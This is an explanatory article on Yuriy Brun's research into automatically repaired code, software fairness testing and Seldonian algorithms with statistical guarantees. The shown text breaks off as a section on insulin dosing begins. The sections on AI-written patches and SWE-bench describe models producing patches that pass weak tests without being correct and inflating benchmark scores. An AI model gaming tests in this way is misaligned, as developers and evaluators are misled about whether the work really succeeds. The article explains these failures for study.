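# Yuriy Brun on Seldonian algorithms, software fairness and machine-checked proofs

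## Brun's career and his studies of automatically repaired code

Yuriy Brun, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, studies how to make software do what people require of it, including software that learns from data and software that AI writes. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) lists two bachelor's degrees and a master's from MIT, all in 2003, and a doctorate from the University of Southern California in 2008. His master's thesis was on using machine learning to find faults in programs. He joined UMass Amherst in 2012 after three years at the University of Washington, and became a full professor in 2021 and an IEEE Fellow in 2025. He co-directs two UMass laboratories, LASER (software engineering) and PLASMA (programming languages and systems). With various colleagues, he has studied whether people can trust automatic code repairs, built Themis, which tests software for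 discrimination, helped devise learning algorithms with statistical guarantees (in *Science*, 2019), and worked on AI systems such as Baldur that write formal proofs.

Brun has expressed his views mainly in papers, including a 2026 research roadmap on trusted software with four co-authors, and in talks. In a 2022 keynote, whose abstract appears in LASER's *Publications*, he warned that automatically generated patches can break as much as they repair and that software trained on data can behave in unsafe, racist or sexist ways. He also argued that machine learning may be part of the solution by helping to verify what software does. He has twice addressed working groups of NITRD, the program through which US federal agencies coordinate computing research. He spoke in January 2021 on preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines and in June 2023 on proving software correct automatically.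 None of the 65 talks he lists has a title about catastrophic AI risk, AI regulation or a pause in AI development.

### How repair tools work, and why their patches overfit

A specification states what a program must or must not do, so that people can check the program against it. For example, the specification of a small function called med is that it takes three whole numbers and returns the middle one. Nobody can try every triple, so programmers write a test suite, a finite list of inputs with the right output for each. One test might require that med(0, 2, 3) return 2. The suite is only a partial specification because it doesn't say what the function should do on any other input. Held-out tests are tests that the person or tool writing the code never gets to use. Someone else runs them afterwards to find out whether the code works in general or only on the listed examples.

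Automated program repair tools propose changes to a program's code to fix a bug. The tools in Brun's early studies follow a generate-and-validate scheme. The user supplies a buggy program and a test suite with at least one failing test. The tool generates candidate patches, runs the tests on each, and reports a repair when one passes them all.

GenProg, one such tool, first finds which statements run during the failing tests, since the bug is probably among them. It makes a batch of random edits there, deleting code or copying in code from elsewhere in the program, where similar logic is often written correctly. It scores each edited version by a weighted count of the tests it passes, favors high scorers when choosing which versions to keep, recombines and mutates those, and repeats the cycle until a version passes every test or time runs out. A second tool, TrpAutoRepair, tries single random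 edits instead of evolving versions over many cycles. It runs the most informative tests first and drops a candidate at its first failure.

*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015), with Brun as last author, shows how a GenProg repair can go wrong, using a student's attempt at med, which should return the middle of three inputs, a, b and c. The student's code checks whether a is in the middle, then b, then c, but for c it covers only the order a < c < b. When the order is b < c < a, no branch applies and the function ends without returning an answer. GenProg had six tests, one of which exposed this bug. One of the patches it produced removes a correct check on a and adds a rule to return c if b is smaller than a. The results for three of the six tests and one held-out test are as follows.

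| Test | Right answer | Student's code | Patched code |
|---|---|---|---|
| med(0, 2, 3) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| med(0, 2, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| med(2, 0, 1) | 1 | no answer | 1 |
| med(6, 2, 8), held out | 6 | 6 | 8 |

When b is smaller than a, three different numbers can be ordered in three ways, and c is in the middle in only one of them. The new rule still passed the six tests because b was smaller than a only in med(2, 0, 1). The patch fixed one case but broke others that the student had got right. It is an overfitting patch, which passes the tests used to find it but behaves wrongly on other inputs.

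The problem comes more from the search itself than from this one tool. Many of the edits a tool can make will pass a given test suite, but relatively few will do what the developer intended, and the suite can't be used to tell them apart. A tool that stops at the first edit to pass may therefore accept an incorrect one.

### Two studies of patch quality

Before 2015, most evaluations of test-based repair used the same tests to build a patch and to judge it, so they could not detect overfitting. Smith and colleagues used separate test suites for the two steps. They collected 998 buggy versions of six small C programs from homework in an introductory course at UC Davis. The instructor's versions of the programs were 13 to 24 lines long. For each program, the instructor wrote one suite from the assignment's requirements, and the researchers generated another, mostly automatically, to exercise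 every branch of a reference solution. The researchers gave the repair tools GenProg and TrpAutoRepair the instructor's tests, or random subsets of them, and scored the resulting patches on the generated suite. Each tool made 62,240 repair attempts, with 20 random starts for each of four subset sizes on 778 eligible buggy versions.

GenProg found at least one patch for 59.9% of the programs and TrpAutoRepair for 57.1%. The median patch from each tool passed 75% of the held-out tests, and the mean was 68.7% for GenProg and 72.1% for TrpAutoRepair. Each held-out suite had six to ten tests, so a typical patch failed about two. On programs that already passed most of their tests, the tools were as likely to break a held-out test as to fix one.

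Patches built from the instructor's suite did far better on the generated suite than patches built from the generated suite did on the instructor's. Patches also did better when they were built from more of the instructor's tests. Trimming patches to their smallest form had no effect on overfitting, and letting several patches vote on each output helped only marginally because the patches tended to be too similar. The students' own fixes overfitted too. They scored slightly higher on average than the tools' patches, but the difference was not statistically significant. The students were beginners working against a hidden grading suite, so the comparison is weak evidence about professionals.

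One objection to the earlier results was that they came from homework rather than real software. *Quality of Automated Program Repair on Real-World Defects* (Motwani, Soto and colleagues, 2022), which Brun co-wrote, tested repair tools on 357 bugs that developers had made in five open-source Java projects. The tools were Java versions of GenProg and TrpAutoRepair, plus two that draw on human repairs. Par applies 12 templates taken from developers' fixes, and SimFix adapts similar code from the same project using patterns mined from developers' patches. The tools produced a patch in 1,462 of 21,777 attempts, and 106 of the bugs were patched by at least one tool.

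Held-out tests were harder to get here than in a classroom, so the researchers generated them with the test generator EvoSuite, using the developer's repaired code as the standard of correct behavior. They kept only the 71 bugs for which the new tests ran every line of the methods the developer had changed and at least 80% of the surrounding classes. The median suite had 648 tests. The last three columns below cover only those 71 bugs, and the last two compare each tool's best patch for a bug with the unpatched code.

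| Tool | Bugs patched, of 357 | Patches passing every held-out test | Best patch improved the code | Best patch made it worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 49 | 24.3% | 33.3% | 24.2% |
| Par | 38 | 13.8% | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| SimFix | 68 | 46.1% | 45.8% | 16.7% |
| TrpAutoRepair | 44 | 19.5% | 32.3% | 41.9% |

The average patch passed about 96% of the held-out tests, while the unpatched code passed 98.3%. Most of a large program already works before a repair, so the percentage of tests passed is a poor guide to whether the repair helped. Of the best patches from each tool for each bug, 65% left the code no better or made it worse.

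Motwani and colleagues acknowledge that using the developer's version as the standard biases the measurement toward patches that behave like it. Some wrong patches will pass any finite test suite, however, which biases the measurement the other way, and they consider their overall estimate of overfitting conservative. The study also gave only mixed support to the advice to write better tests. Larger suites produced better patches, but suites that covered more of the code were associated with worse ones, and both effects were extremely small. The 2015 study used suite size as a proxy for coverage, so it could not have separated their effects.

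Tests can carry too little information to guide a repair, so in 2023 Motwani and Brun combined test runs with the text of bug reports to decide which lines to edit. According to LASER's summary, the repair tool Arja correctly fixed 28 of 689 real bugs with this method, against 21 when it relied on test runs alone. SequenceR went from 10 to 12, and SimFix stayed at 30. All three tools still left the great majority of the bugs without a correct fix.

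### What a wrong suggestion does to a developer

Companies such as Facebook and Bloomberg already show generated patches to their programmers as suggestions. A wrong patch does limited harm if the programmer notices that it is wrong. *Automated Program Repair, What Is It Good For?* (Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun, 2024) reports a controlled experiment that tested whether programmers notice, with 40 developers who had a median of six years' experience. They worked on nine real bugs in open-source Java projects over 160 debugging sessions. In some sessions they had only the project's tests, and in others they also saw a code suggestion that made all the tests pass. The suggestion came from either the project's developers or one of three repair tools. The tools' suggestions were either correct or overfitted, termed "deceptive" in the study.

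A correct suggestion from a tool raised the odds of fixing the bug by 14,000%, and a deceptive one lowered them by 65%. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a correct suggestion multiplied them by 141. If a developer would fix a bug half the time with tests alone, the reported effects would put the success rate at about 99% with a correct suggestion and about 26% with a deceptive one. Odds ratios become very large when nearly everyone in a group succeeds, and 160 sessions spread over several conditions are too few to estimate such a ratio precisely, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the 14,000% figure.

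Developers were more likely to submit a patch when they had any suggestion. This helps to explain the harm, because a deceptive suggestion passes every test, and developers would normally take that as a sign that they can stop. Eladawy and colleagues found no significant difference between novices and veterans in how suggestions affected them. Participants nevertheless had a strongly positive impression of the tools. Whether such tools help on balance therefore depends on how often the patches that pass the tests are correct, and the two earlier studies had found that rate to be low.

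### AI-written patches

Large language models have superseded GenProg and its contemporaries. A model can write a fix from the code and a description of the problem, without rearranging existing statements. The steps around the model have changed less. *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (2026) describes a typical pipeline that still locates the fault, generates a patch and validates it by compiling the code, running tests or analyzing it further. The survey lists overfitting to the test suite among the persistent risks, along with patches that suppress a symptom without meeting the specification. Some developers also use test results as a reward in training the model, so a weak test suite can harm both the training and the validation of patches.

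It is harder to determine how often AI patches pass tests but are still wrong. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) classifies the mistakes that language models make in repair and finds that 16.38% of them are overfitting patches. Because this is a share of the mistakes rather than of all patches, it does not show that models overfit less than SimFix or Par did. The most common mistake was misidentifying the cause of the bug. Some of the overfitting patches resulted from this same mistake, and others had a condition that was slightly too broad or too narrow, much like the patched med.

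Not everyone thinks the problem is serious. *Exploring Generalizable Automated Program Repair with Large Language Models* (2025) cites an analysis of several repair approaches which concluded that overfitting may matter less than researchers had assumed, and on that basis counts a patch as a success if it passes the tests. The choice is convenient, because tests run automatically and expert review does not. It carries a risk in combination with repeated sampling, though. The study draws n = 15 patches per bug and reports pass@k, the chance that at least one of k patches picked from them passes. If c of the n patches pass, then for a single bug

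$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

If three of 15 patches pass the tests, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is about 74%. The formula gives the same result whether those three patches are correct or all overfit, so if they overfit, drawing more samples only inflates the score.

The same weakness affects SWE-bench, a benchmark that asks AI systems to resolve real issues from open-source projects and scores them by running tests. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025), which credits Smith and colleagues with coining the term "overfitting patch", found it unclear to what extent the teams submitting results knew of the problem or accounted for it. The study attributes this to AI researchers often relying on the tests alone, whereas software engineering researchers look for semantic correctness. Yu and colleagues (2026), cited in *Decided or Open?* (2026), strengthened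 a benchmark's tests adversarially and reported that the original success rates had been inflated.

In February 2026, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI gave up on that version of the benchmark. The company said it was no longer a useful measure because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. Rejecting correct solutions is the reverse of overfitting, and makes a model look worse than it is. Since the same benchmark can also contain tests that are too loose, which make a model look better, its score does not show how many of its patches a careful reviewer would accept.

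## Testing software for discrimination

A program can pass every test its developers wrote and still treat people unfairly. In *Software Fairness* (2018), Brun and Alexandra Meliou, also of UMass Amherst, argued that software engineers should handle bias as a defect, like crashes and security holes. The causes they list are biased training data, vague requirements, poor design, coding errors and unexpected interactions between components. One of their examples is E-Verify, the US government system that employers use to check whether new employees may work. It rejected naturalized citizens 30 times as often as natural-born ones because of errors in the databases behind it, which a better learning algorithm would not have fixed.

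Brun and Meliou therefore want fairness to be part of every stage of development. Engineers and their clients would first agree on what fairness means for the product, then choose a design that can achieve it and test whether the finished software does. During maintenance they would rerun the tests, since a change to the code or the data can introduce bias.

The main objection is that fairness is a contested social question that passing a test can't settle. Selbst and colleagues argue in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), which *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022) cites, that fairness is a property of social and legal systems, such as courts and employers, rather than of the software they use. On this view, a bail program might pass a fairness test and still make an unjust bail system run faster.

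Brun and Meliou acknowledge that there are dozens of definitions of fairness, that each suits some contexts, and that many cannot be satisfied together. They treat the choice of definition as a requirement to settle with the client before anyone writes a test. A test can then show that a program breaks the rule its owners chose, which is useful even to people who think the rule is too weak. Their proposal offers less guidance on who should choose the rule, or on whether an institution should use software for the decision at all.

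### Definitions of fairness and how they conflict

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or gender, on which decisions should not improperly depend. Johnson, Bartola and colleagues, with Brun as last author, set out the common definitions of fairness in *Fairkit, fairkit, on the wall, who's the fairest of them all?* (2023). For a bank's loan program, let T be the applicant's group (0 or 1), let Y be +1 if the applicant would repay and −1 if not, and let ŷ be +1 if the program approves the loan and −1 if it refuses.

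Demographic parity requires the program to approve the same fraction of each group. The measure of bias is the gap between the two fractions:

$$\left|\Pr(\hat{y}=+1 \mid T=0) - \Pr(\hat{y}=+1 \mid T=1)\right|$$

Equal opportunity concerns only the applicants who would repay, and requires the program to refuse the same fraction of them in each group:

$$\left|\Pr(\hat{y}=-1 \mid T=0, Y=+1) - \Pr(\hat{y}=-1 \mid T=1, Y=+1)\right|$$

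Equalized odds adds the requirement that the program approve the same fraction of those who would not repay. Johnson and colleagues score it by averaging the gaps for these two kinds of error.

Suppose each group has 100 applicants, and 80 in group 0 and 40 in group 1 would repay. The table compares a bank that approves exactly the people who would repay with one that approves the 60 applicants in each group who are most likely to repay.

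| Policy | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone who would repay | 40 points | 0 | 0 |
| Approve 60 in each group | 0 | 25 points | 29 points |

The bank that approves 60 applicants in each group refuses 20 good borrowers in group 0 and lends to 20 people in group 1 who will default. Neither policy satisfies all three definitions. Equal opportunity and equalized odds also require knowing who would have repaid, which a bank never learns about the people it refuses.

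### How Themis generates and scores tests

*Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) introduced Themis, an open-source tool that measures how much a program discriminates. The user supplies the program, the attributes to test and a schema, which lists every input and its possible values. Themis handles only categories, so the user must divide a quantity such as savings into bands. Themis then creates applicants by picking random values from the schema. It only compares the program's outputs with one another, so nobody has to supply the right answer for each test, as the instructor did for med.

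Themis computes two scores. Group discrimination is a difference between groups in how often the program gives a particular output. To measure it for race, Themis holds race at one value, generates many applicants and records the fraction approved, and then does the same for each other race. If those fractions are p₁ to pₘ, the score is

$$d_{\text{group}} = \max(p_1,\dots,p_m) - \min(p_1,\dots,p_m)$$

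This extends demographic parity to any number of groups. Causal discrimination is a change in the output when only a protected attribute changes. Here Themis generates an applicant, runs the program, changes the race and nothing else, and runs the program again. The score is the fraction of applicants for whom some such change alters the decision:

$$d_{\text{causal}} = \frac{\left|\{k \in K : S(k') \neq S(k) \text{ for some } k' \text{ that differs from } k \text{ only in } X'\}\right|}{|K|}$$

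K is the set of all possible inputs, S(k) is the decision on input k, and X′ is the set of attributes being tested.

Running every possible input would take too long for most programs, so Themis estimates the scores from a sample. The user sets a confidence level and an acceptable error ε. After a minimum number of samples, Themis stops as soon as

$$z^*\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{r}} < \varepsilon$$

where r is the number of samples so far, p is the fraction of them that count toward the score, and z* depends on the confidence level (about 2.58 for 99%). The minimum is important because the formula gives an error of zero for as long as p is zero, even after a single sample.

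Consider a loan program whose inputs are race (green or purple), country (A or B) and savings (ten bands). It approves the following applicants.

| Country | Green applicants | Purple applicants |
|---|---|---|
| A | Top 2 savings bands | Top 6 savings bands |
| B | Top 6 savings bands | Top 2 savings bands |

The program approves eight of the 20 possible green applicants, two in country A and six in country B, or 40%. It also approves 40% of the purple applicants, so the group score for race is zero. But in each country, changing the race of anyone in the third to sixth savings bands reverses the decision. This affects 16 of the 40 possible applicants, so the causal score is 40%. Themis would need about 640 samples to estimate that score with 99% confidence and a margin of error of 0.05, but because it stores earlier results, it would run this small program at most 40 times.

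Themis can also search for every set of attributes whose score exceeds a threshold. This search would find the loan program's discrimination even by the group measure, because in country A the program approves 20% of green applicants and 60% of purple applicants. The search is difficult because there are so many sets to consider, 8,191 for a program with 13 attributes.

Galhotra and colleagues proved that adding an attribute to a set can never lower its score. If changing race reverses the decision for 40% of applicants, then allowing race, age or both to change must reverse it for at least 40%. Themis can therefore skip many sets, because once a set exceeds the threshold, no larger set that contains it needs testing.

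### What Themis found

Galhotra and colleagues tested 20 versions of eight decision-making systems. They trained some versions on US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000, and others on German credit records to predict who was a good credit risk. Twelve versions came from four methods that other researchers had designed to avoid discrimination by race or gender. The other eight used standard machine learning.

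The methods designed to be fair did not reliably prevent discrimination. On the census data, a decision tree modified to avoid gender discrimination had a group score of 0.52% for gender but a causal score of 11.27%, meaning that changing only the recorded gender reversed the prediction for about one input in nine. The same tree had a causal score of 38.4% for race, which suggests that suppressing one kind of bias can increase another. Except for logistic regression, the standard methods typically discriminated less than the ones designed for fairness.

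Scores for sets of attributes were higher still. The decision tree scored 77.2% for gender, marital status and race together, and one of the standard models scored 98.1% for country and race. These figures are fractions of the inputs that the schema allows, not of real people. Marital status may predict income well, so a high score for a set that includes it is not necessarily evidence of improper bias. Galhotra and colleagues say that discrimination in their sense need not be bad and that the user has to judge whether it is.

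Skipping sets of attributes reduced the number of tests by an average factor of 2,849 for group discrimination and 148 for causal discrimination, at 99% confidence and an error of 0.05. In one case the number fell from 7,033,150 to 672. A few very large reductions dominate those averages, and the geometric means, which are less sensitive to extremes, were 151 and 26. For some systems the reduction was less than a factor of two. Themis reduces the number of tests most when small sets of attributes already exceed the threshold, so a fair program takes the longest to check.

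### Proxies and unrealistic inputs

Themis tests only for the attributes that a user names or includes in the schema, so it can't reveal bias against a group that nobody thought to record. It can also miss bias that works through a proxy, an input that correlates with a protected attribute, as zip code does with race in the United States. If a lender's program doesn't use race but rejects everyone in certain zip codes, changing an applicant's race never changes the decision, so the causal score for race is zero. The group score is also zero, because Themis picks race and zip code independently and so removes the correlation that produces the racial disparity.

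In 2016 Amazon's software left minority neighborhoods out of free same-day delivery, although it did not consider race explicitly. To find such bias, a user can give Themis a set of inputs that represents the real population, and Themis computes its discrimination scores on them. Galhotra and colleagues call the result apparent discrimination. Themis can't attach a confidence level to it, because its accuracy depends on how well the user's sample represents the population. The 2017 study did not evaluate this use.

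Random inputs can also overstate how much a program discriminates in practice. Education correlates with age, so changing one without the other may create people who hardly exist, such as teenagers with doctorates. A program might discriminate among such people in tests but never be used on any.

### Comparing models on fairness and accuracy

Themis measures discrimination in a finished program. By then a data scientist has usually chosen one model from many, often by accuracy alone. Fairkit-learn, a toolkit by Johnson and colleagues, helps data scientists consider fairness when making that choice. It trains many models with different learning algorithms and settings, scores each on the measures the user picks, and plots only the Pareto-optimal ones. A model is Pareto-optimal if no other model is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Suppose that model A is 80% accurate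 with a 10-point gap between groups, B is 78% accurate with a 4-point gap, and C is 77% accurate with a 6-point gap. The plot omits C because B is more accurate and has a smaller gap. The user must still decide whether B's smaller gap is worth losing 2 points of accuracy compared with A.

On COMPAS data, which records whether defendants in a Florida county were arrested again, Fairkit-learn narrowed about 80 models to seven. Among those, a model with 63% accuracy was much fairer than one with 68%.

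Johnson and colleagues tested Fairkit-learn with 54 software engineering students. Each student used it, the standard machine-learning library scikit-learn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, each on a different dataset, to look for the most accurate model, the fairest model and the model that best balanced the two. Fairkit-learn did best at finding a balance, with models that were generally fairer than those from the other tools and about as accurate. AI Fairness 360 generally did better when fairness was the only aim. The students did the work as homework and only one reported industry experience as a data scientist, so the result may not apply to professionals. IBM's tool also had no built-in search over models, and much of Fairkit-learn's advantage may come from having one.

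The study also recorded how the students judged fairness with scikit-learn, which has no measure of it. Of the 25 who used some metric, 21 used accuracy or something close to it. Eight of them picked a model as the fairest because it was the most accurate, while three believed that lower accuracy meant more fairness. Another 15 students said they made an educated guess. This supports one part of Brun and Meliou's case, that engineers need explicit definitions and tools because their intuitions about fairness contradict one another.

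### How people respond to a biased model

Measuring bias helps only if the people who choose a model take the result into account. Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues (2023), in *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?*, tested whether people do, using an investment game that Brun helped design. Participants chose between two models after seeing each model's past returns for men and women. For example, one might have returned 50% to everyone, and the other 40% to men and 80% to women. Choosing the fair model always meant accepting a lower average return.

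In the main experiment, with 1,326 participants, women chose the fair model 48.7% of the time and men 35.9%. Self-interest mattered a great deal. Among people investing for themselves, 26.1% of women and 17.3% of men chose the fair model when the bias favored their own gender, compared with 68.5% and 49.6% when it went against them.

Participants also chose the fair model more often when they read the returns as text (49.8%) than when they saw a bar chart (34.8%). A follow-up experiment with fewer combinations of returns slightly reversed this (41.0% for text, 42.7% for charts). Gaba and colleagues argue that the two experiments are not comparable, because the follow-up covered only a small part of the original range. Even so, the reversal makes it hard to recommend text over charts in general.

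Labels had a clearer effect. With a bar chart alone, participants chose the fair model 38.0% of the time. A warning that the biased model was unfair raised this to 54.2%, and the same warning placed wrongly on the fair model lowered it to 25.4%. Many people evidently trusted the label over the chart, so an incorrect fairness warning could do damage. However, the participants had no money at stake and might have behaved differently if they had.

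Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, again including Brun, asked in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) whether people trust a model more when they understand it better. The 818 participants, mostly not experts, saw a model's decisions on seven loan applicants, with a chart showing how much each fact about the applicant had counted. The original model, trained on census data, approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women in a test set. Across six existing kinds of chart, people who understood the model better trusted it less, though the correlation was modest (−0.28). They were also more likely to notice that the model was unfair, and people who noticed trusted it less. Once the statistical analysis took perceived bias into account, understanding had no significant effect on trust.

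Kaufman and colleagues ran three experiments that each changed one thing, because a correlation can't show what causes what. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

| Change | Understanding | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart states the size of each effect | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Fairer model, same kind of chart | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Same biased model, chart that makes bias less noticeable | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

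The fairer model came from a Seldonian algorithm, which trains a model under a fairness constraint. Its accuracy was 79.0%, against 81.4% for the original. The drop in trust from a clearer chart is a good outcome, since the original model did not deserve much trust. The effect of the less revealing chart is more worrying, because it raised trust in a model that was as biased as before. A company could use such a chart to make a biased product look acceptable. These results come from one simple loan task in which participants could see that sex was an input, which may have prompted them to look for bias.

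### Testing language models

Themis can't test a language model directly, because the model's inputs and outputs are free text rather than a short list of categories. Researchers instead apply the idea behind causal discrimination through metamorphic testing, which checks how a program's output responds to a known change in its input. For example, a tester can submit the same job application under a man's name and a woman's name and check that the recommendation stays the same. *GenFair* (2025) presents a tool that generates varied prompts of this kind to find bias against combinations of attributes. *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) makes small changes to the inputs of systems that look up documents before they answer. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), which cites the Themis paper, proposes a more systematic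 framework. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists several other tools.

Testers of free text must also decide which differences between outputs count, a problem that Themis avoided. Two loan decisions either match or they don't, but two paragraphs of advice can differ in wording without differing in substance, and a model may answer the same prompt differently each time.

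Researchers still don't agree on what to measure. In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that researchers have found correlations between the demographic details in prompts and the responses, but argue that it remains unclear how to apply stricter definitions, such as group fairness, to general-purpose models. Unlike a loan program, a chatbot has no fixed pool of applicants and no single outcome to compare. In *The Mismeasure of Man and Models*, Hannah Chen of the UVA Security Research Group considers a narrower task, in which language models' predictions help distribute scarce resources or opportunities. Chen reports that even here, current bias metrics do not reliably reflect the disparities in who receives them.

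## Seldonian algorithms and their statistical guarantees

Themis measures bias in an existing program. Another approach is to design the learning algorithm so that it rarely returns a model that violates a requirement such as fairness. In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (*Science*, 2019), Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues proposed a framework for designing such algorithms, which they call Seldonian after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. Philip Thomas of UMass Amherst conceived the idea, with early guidance from Andrew Barto, and formalized it with Emma Brunskill of Stanford. Brun and Stephen Giguere concentrated on the classification experiments, and all six authors wrote the paper.

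### Constraining the algorithm

An ordinary learning algorithm looks for the model that scores best on an objective, such as accuracy. A user who also wants to limit a harm can add a penalty for it to the objective, but must then choose the penalty's weight, and the right weight depends on the data. A model that looks harmless on a small sample may also still do harm on new cases.

Thomas and colleagues start from what the designer of an algorithm should aim for. Let D be the training data, a the algorithm, and a(D) the model that the algorithm returns. The designer's problem is

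$$\max_{a} f(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr\big(g_i(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta_i \ \text{ for every } i$$

Here f measures how useful the algorithm is, and each g measures undesirable behavior and must be zero or less. A behavioral constraint pairs a g with a δ, the highest acceptable probability that g is above zero. If a bank wants the average harm to applicants to be at most 0.10, g is the average harm minus 0.10. Finding the best possible algorithm is usually intractable, so a Seldonian algorithm has to satisfy the constraints but only has to try to maximize f.

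The probability comes from the random sampling of the training data. If the bank could collect many training sets and train a model on each, with δ = 0.05 at most about 5% of the runs would produce a model that breaks the constraint. The guarantee does not mean that 95% of a model's decisions are harmless. UMass Amherst's web page about the work, *AI Safety*, explains that the guarantee is not absolute because an algorithm that had to be certain of never causing harm could not act at all.

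The framework moves much of the work of ensuring safety from the user of an algorithm to its designer. The designer has to write an algorithm that can handle many definitions of g, and the user supplies the definition and δ. In one version, the user types an expression such as |FN[male] − FN[female]| ≤ 0.1, which keeps the false negative rates for men and women within 10 percentage points of each other. In another, the user only has to recognize bad outcomes in past records and doesn't need to know what caused them.

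The user must still know what to forbid. Thomas and colleagues say their framework does not give machines human-like values or prevent harms the user never considered. For example, a bank that constrains only the gap between men and women gets no guarantee about race.

### Candidate selection and the safety test

A typical Seldonian algorithm first splits its data in two. In the regression algorithms that Thomas and colleagues built, 20% of the data goes to candidate selection, which picks a model, and 80% goes to the safety test, which computes an upper bound on g for that model. If the bound is zero or less, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise, it returns No Solution Found.

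The split has the same purpose as held-out tests in program repair. If an algorithm tested every model on the same data and accepted any that passed, the chance of accepting a harmful one could rise to δ times the number of models. The safety test avoids this by checking one model on data that wasn't used to choose it.

The guarantee therefore comes entirely from the safety test and holds even if the candidate is poor. Good candidate selection makes the algorithm more likely to return a model. The selection step searches for a model that does well on the main objective and is also likely to pass the test, and it doubles the predicted margin of error because its estimates tend to be too optimistic.

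Suppose the bank scores the harm to each applicant from 0 to 1, sets a limit of 0.10 on the average and chooses δ = 0.05. Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound on the true average that is valid for any distribution of independent scores within a known range:

$$U = \bar{Z} + b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

where Z̄ is the average score in the held-out data, b is the width of the range (here 1) and m is the number of held-out cases.

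| Held-out cases | Observed average | Margin | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.08 | 0.027 | 0.107 | No Solution Found |
| 5,000 | 0.08 | 0.017 | 0.097 | Model returned |

The observed harm is the same in both rows. With 2,000 cases, the model may be acceptable, but the bank doesn't have enough evidence to say so. This model would need about 3,745 cases to pass, and halving the margin takes four times as much data.

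Because Hoeffding's inequality makes so few assumptions, its bounds are often much wider than necessary. A quasi-Seldonian algorithm uses an approximate bound instead. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), an early version of the proposal, already included this option. The usual choice is Student's t-test, which assumes that the sample average is normally distributed, as is roughly true for large samples. If every harm score in the bank's data is either 0 or 1, the t-test gives an upper bound of about 0.090 with 2,000 cases, and about 500 cases would be enough to pass. In a simulated hiring problem, Thomas and colleagues found that the Hoeffding version needed around 300,000 applicants to return a model more than half the time, while the t-test version needed around 10,000.

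The approximation is least reliable for rare harms. If a harm never occurs in the held-out sample, the scores don't vary, so the t-test's margin is zero, however small the sample. Hoeffding's inequality would still give a positive margin. Thomas and colleagues ask designers of quasi-Seldonian algorithms to state their assumptions clearly, since users may not know which ones are false.

### What No Solution Found means in practice

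An algorithm may return No Solution Found because it has too little data or because the constraints conflict, as some definitions of fairness do. Thomas and colleagues list explaining the reason to the user as an open problem. After that result, a bank that already has a way of deciding on loans can keep using it. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that the framework may not be suitable when someone must make a decision and has nothing to fall back on.

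The guarantee limits the chance that a run returns a harmful model to δ, counting No Solution Found as safe. The share of returned models that are harmful can be much higher. If every candidate in 1,000 runs broke the constraint, about 50 might still pass the test at δ = 0.05. All 50 returned models would be harmful, but the guarantee would hold because the other 950 runs returned nothing. Repeated runs also increase the risk. Over k runs, the chance of getting at least one harmful model is up to kδ, which is 50% for ten runs at δ = 0.05. Thomas and colleagues suggest methods that would keep this overall chance below δ, but leave them to future work.

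### Experiments on students' grades

The first experiment used records of 43,303 Brazilian university students to predict their grade point averages (GPAs) from nine entrance exams. Discrimination was measured as the difference between the average prediction errors for men and women. A model could predict higher grades for one group if that group earned them, but it could not systematically overrate one and underrate the other. The limit on this difference was 0.05 grade points on a four-point scale, with δ = 0.05.

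| Method | Gap between men and women, in grade points |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.28 |
| Neural network | 0.27 |
| Random forest | 0.27 |
| Linear regression, light penalty for the gap | 0.26 |
| Linear regression, heavier penalty | 0.04 |
| Quasi-Seldonian regression | 0.03 |

The three standard methods overrated men and underrated women. The heavier penalty also brought the gap under the limit, but the lighter one had almost no effect, and a user would not know beforehand which weight to choose. The quasi-Seldonian model's predictions were slightly less accurate overall. Each of the 43,303 training runs left out a single student, so the runs used almost identical data and can't show how often the algorithm would fail on new samples.

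Brun and Giguere worked on the classification experiments, which tested that directly. The task was to predict whether a student's GPA would be at least 3.0. For each of several sample sizes, the researchers trained models on 250 random samples and checked them on a larger set of other students. They repeated this for five definitions of fairness: demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds, predictive equality (equal false positive rates) and disparate impact (one group's rate of positive predictions must be at least 80% of the other's).

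The Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms broke the constraint in fewer than 5% of trials for every definition and sample size. Two existing methods, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, each broke it more often under at least one definition. The comparison is partly unfair because Fairness Constraints was meant only to limit disparate impact, and the available Fairlearn code covered just two of the five definitions. But both often returned unfair models from small samples even under definitions they were designed for.

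The Seldonian algorithms often returned no model when samples were small, and the models they did return were sometimes less accurate. With enough data, their accuracy came close to that of the most accurate alternatives. The fairness limits were fairly loose. For demographic parity, the model could give positive predictions to one group up to 15 percentage points more often than to the other, and a tighter limit would have required more data.

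### Simulated insulin dosing

Thomas and Brunskill led the third set of experiments, which applied the framework to reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns from the results of its decisions. The task was to adjust a calculator that tells a person with type 1 diabetes how much insulin to inject before a meal:

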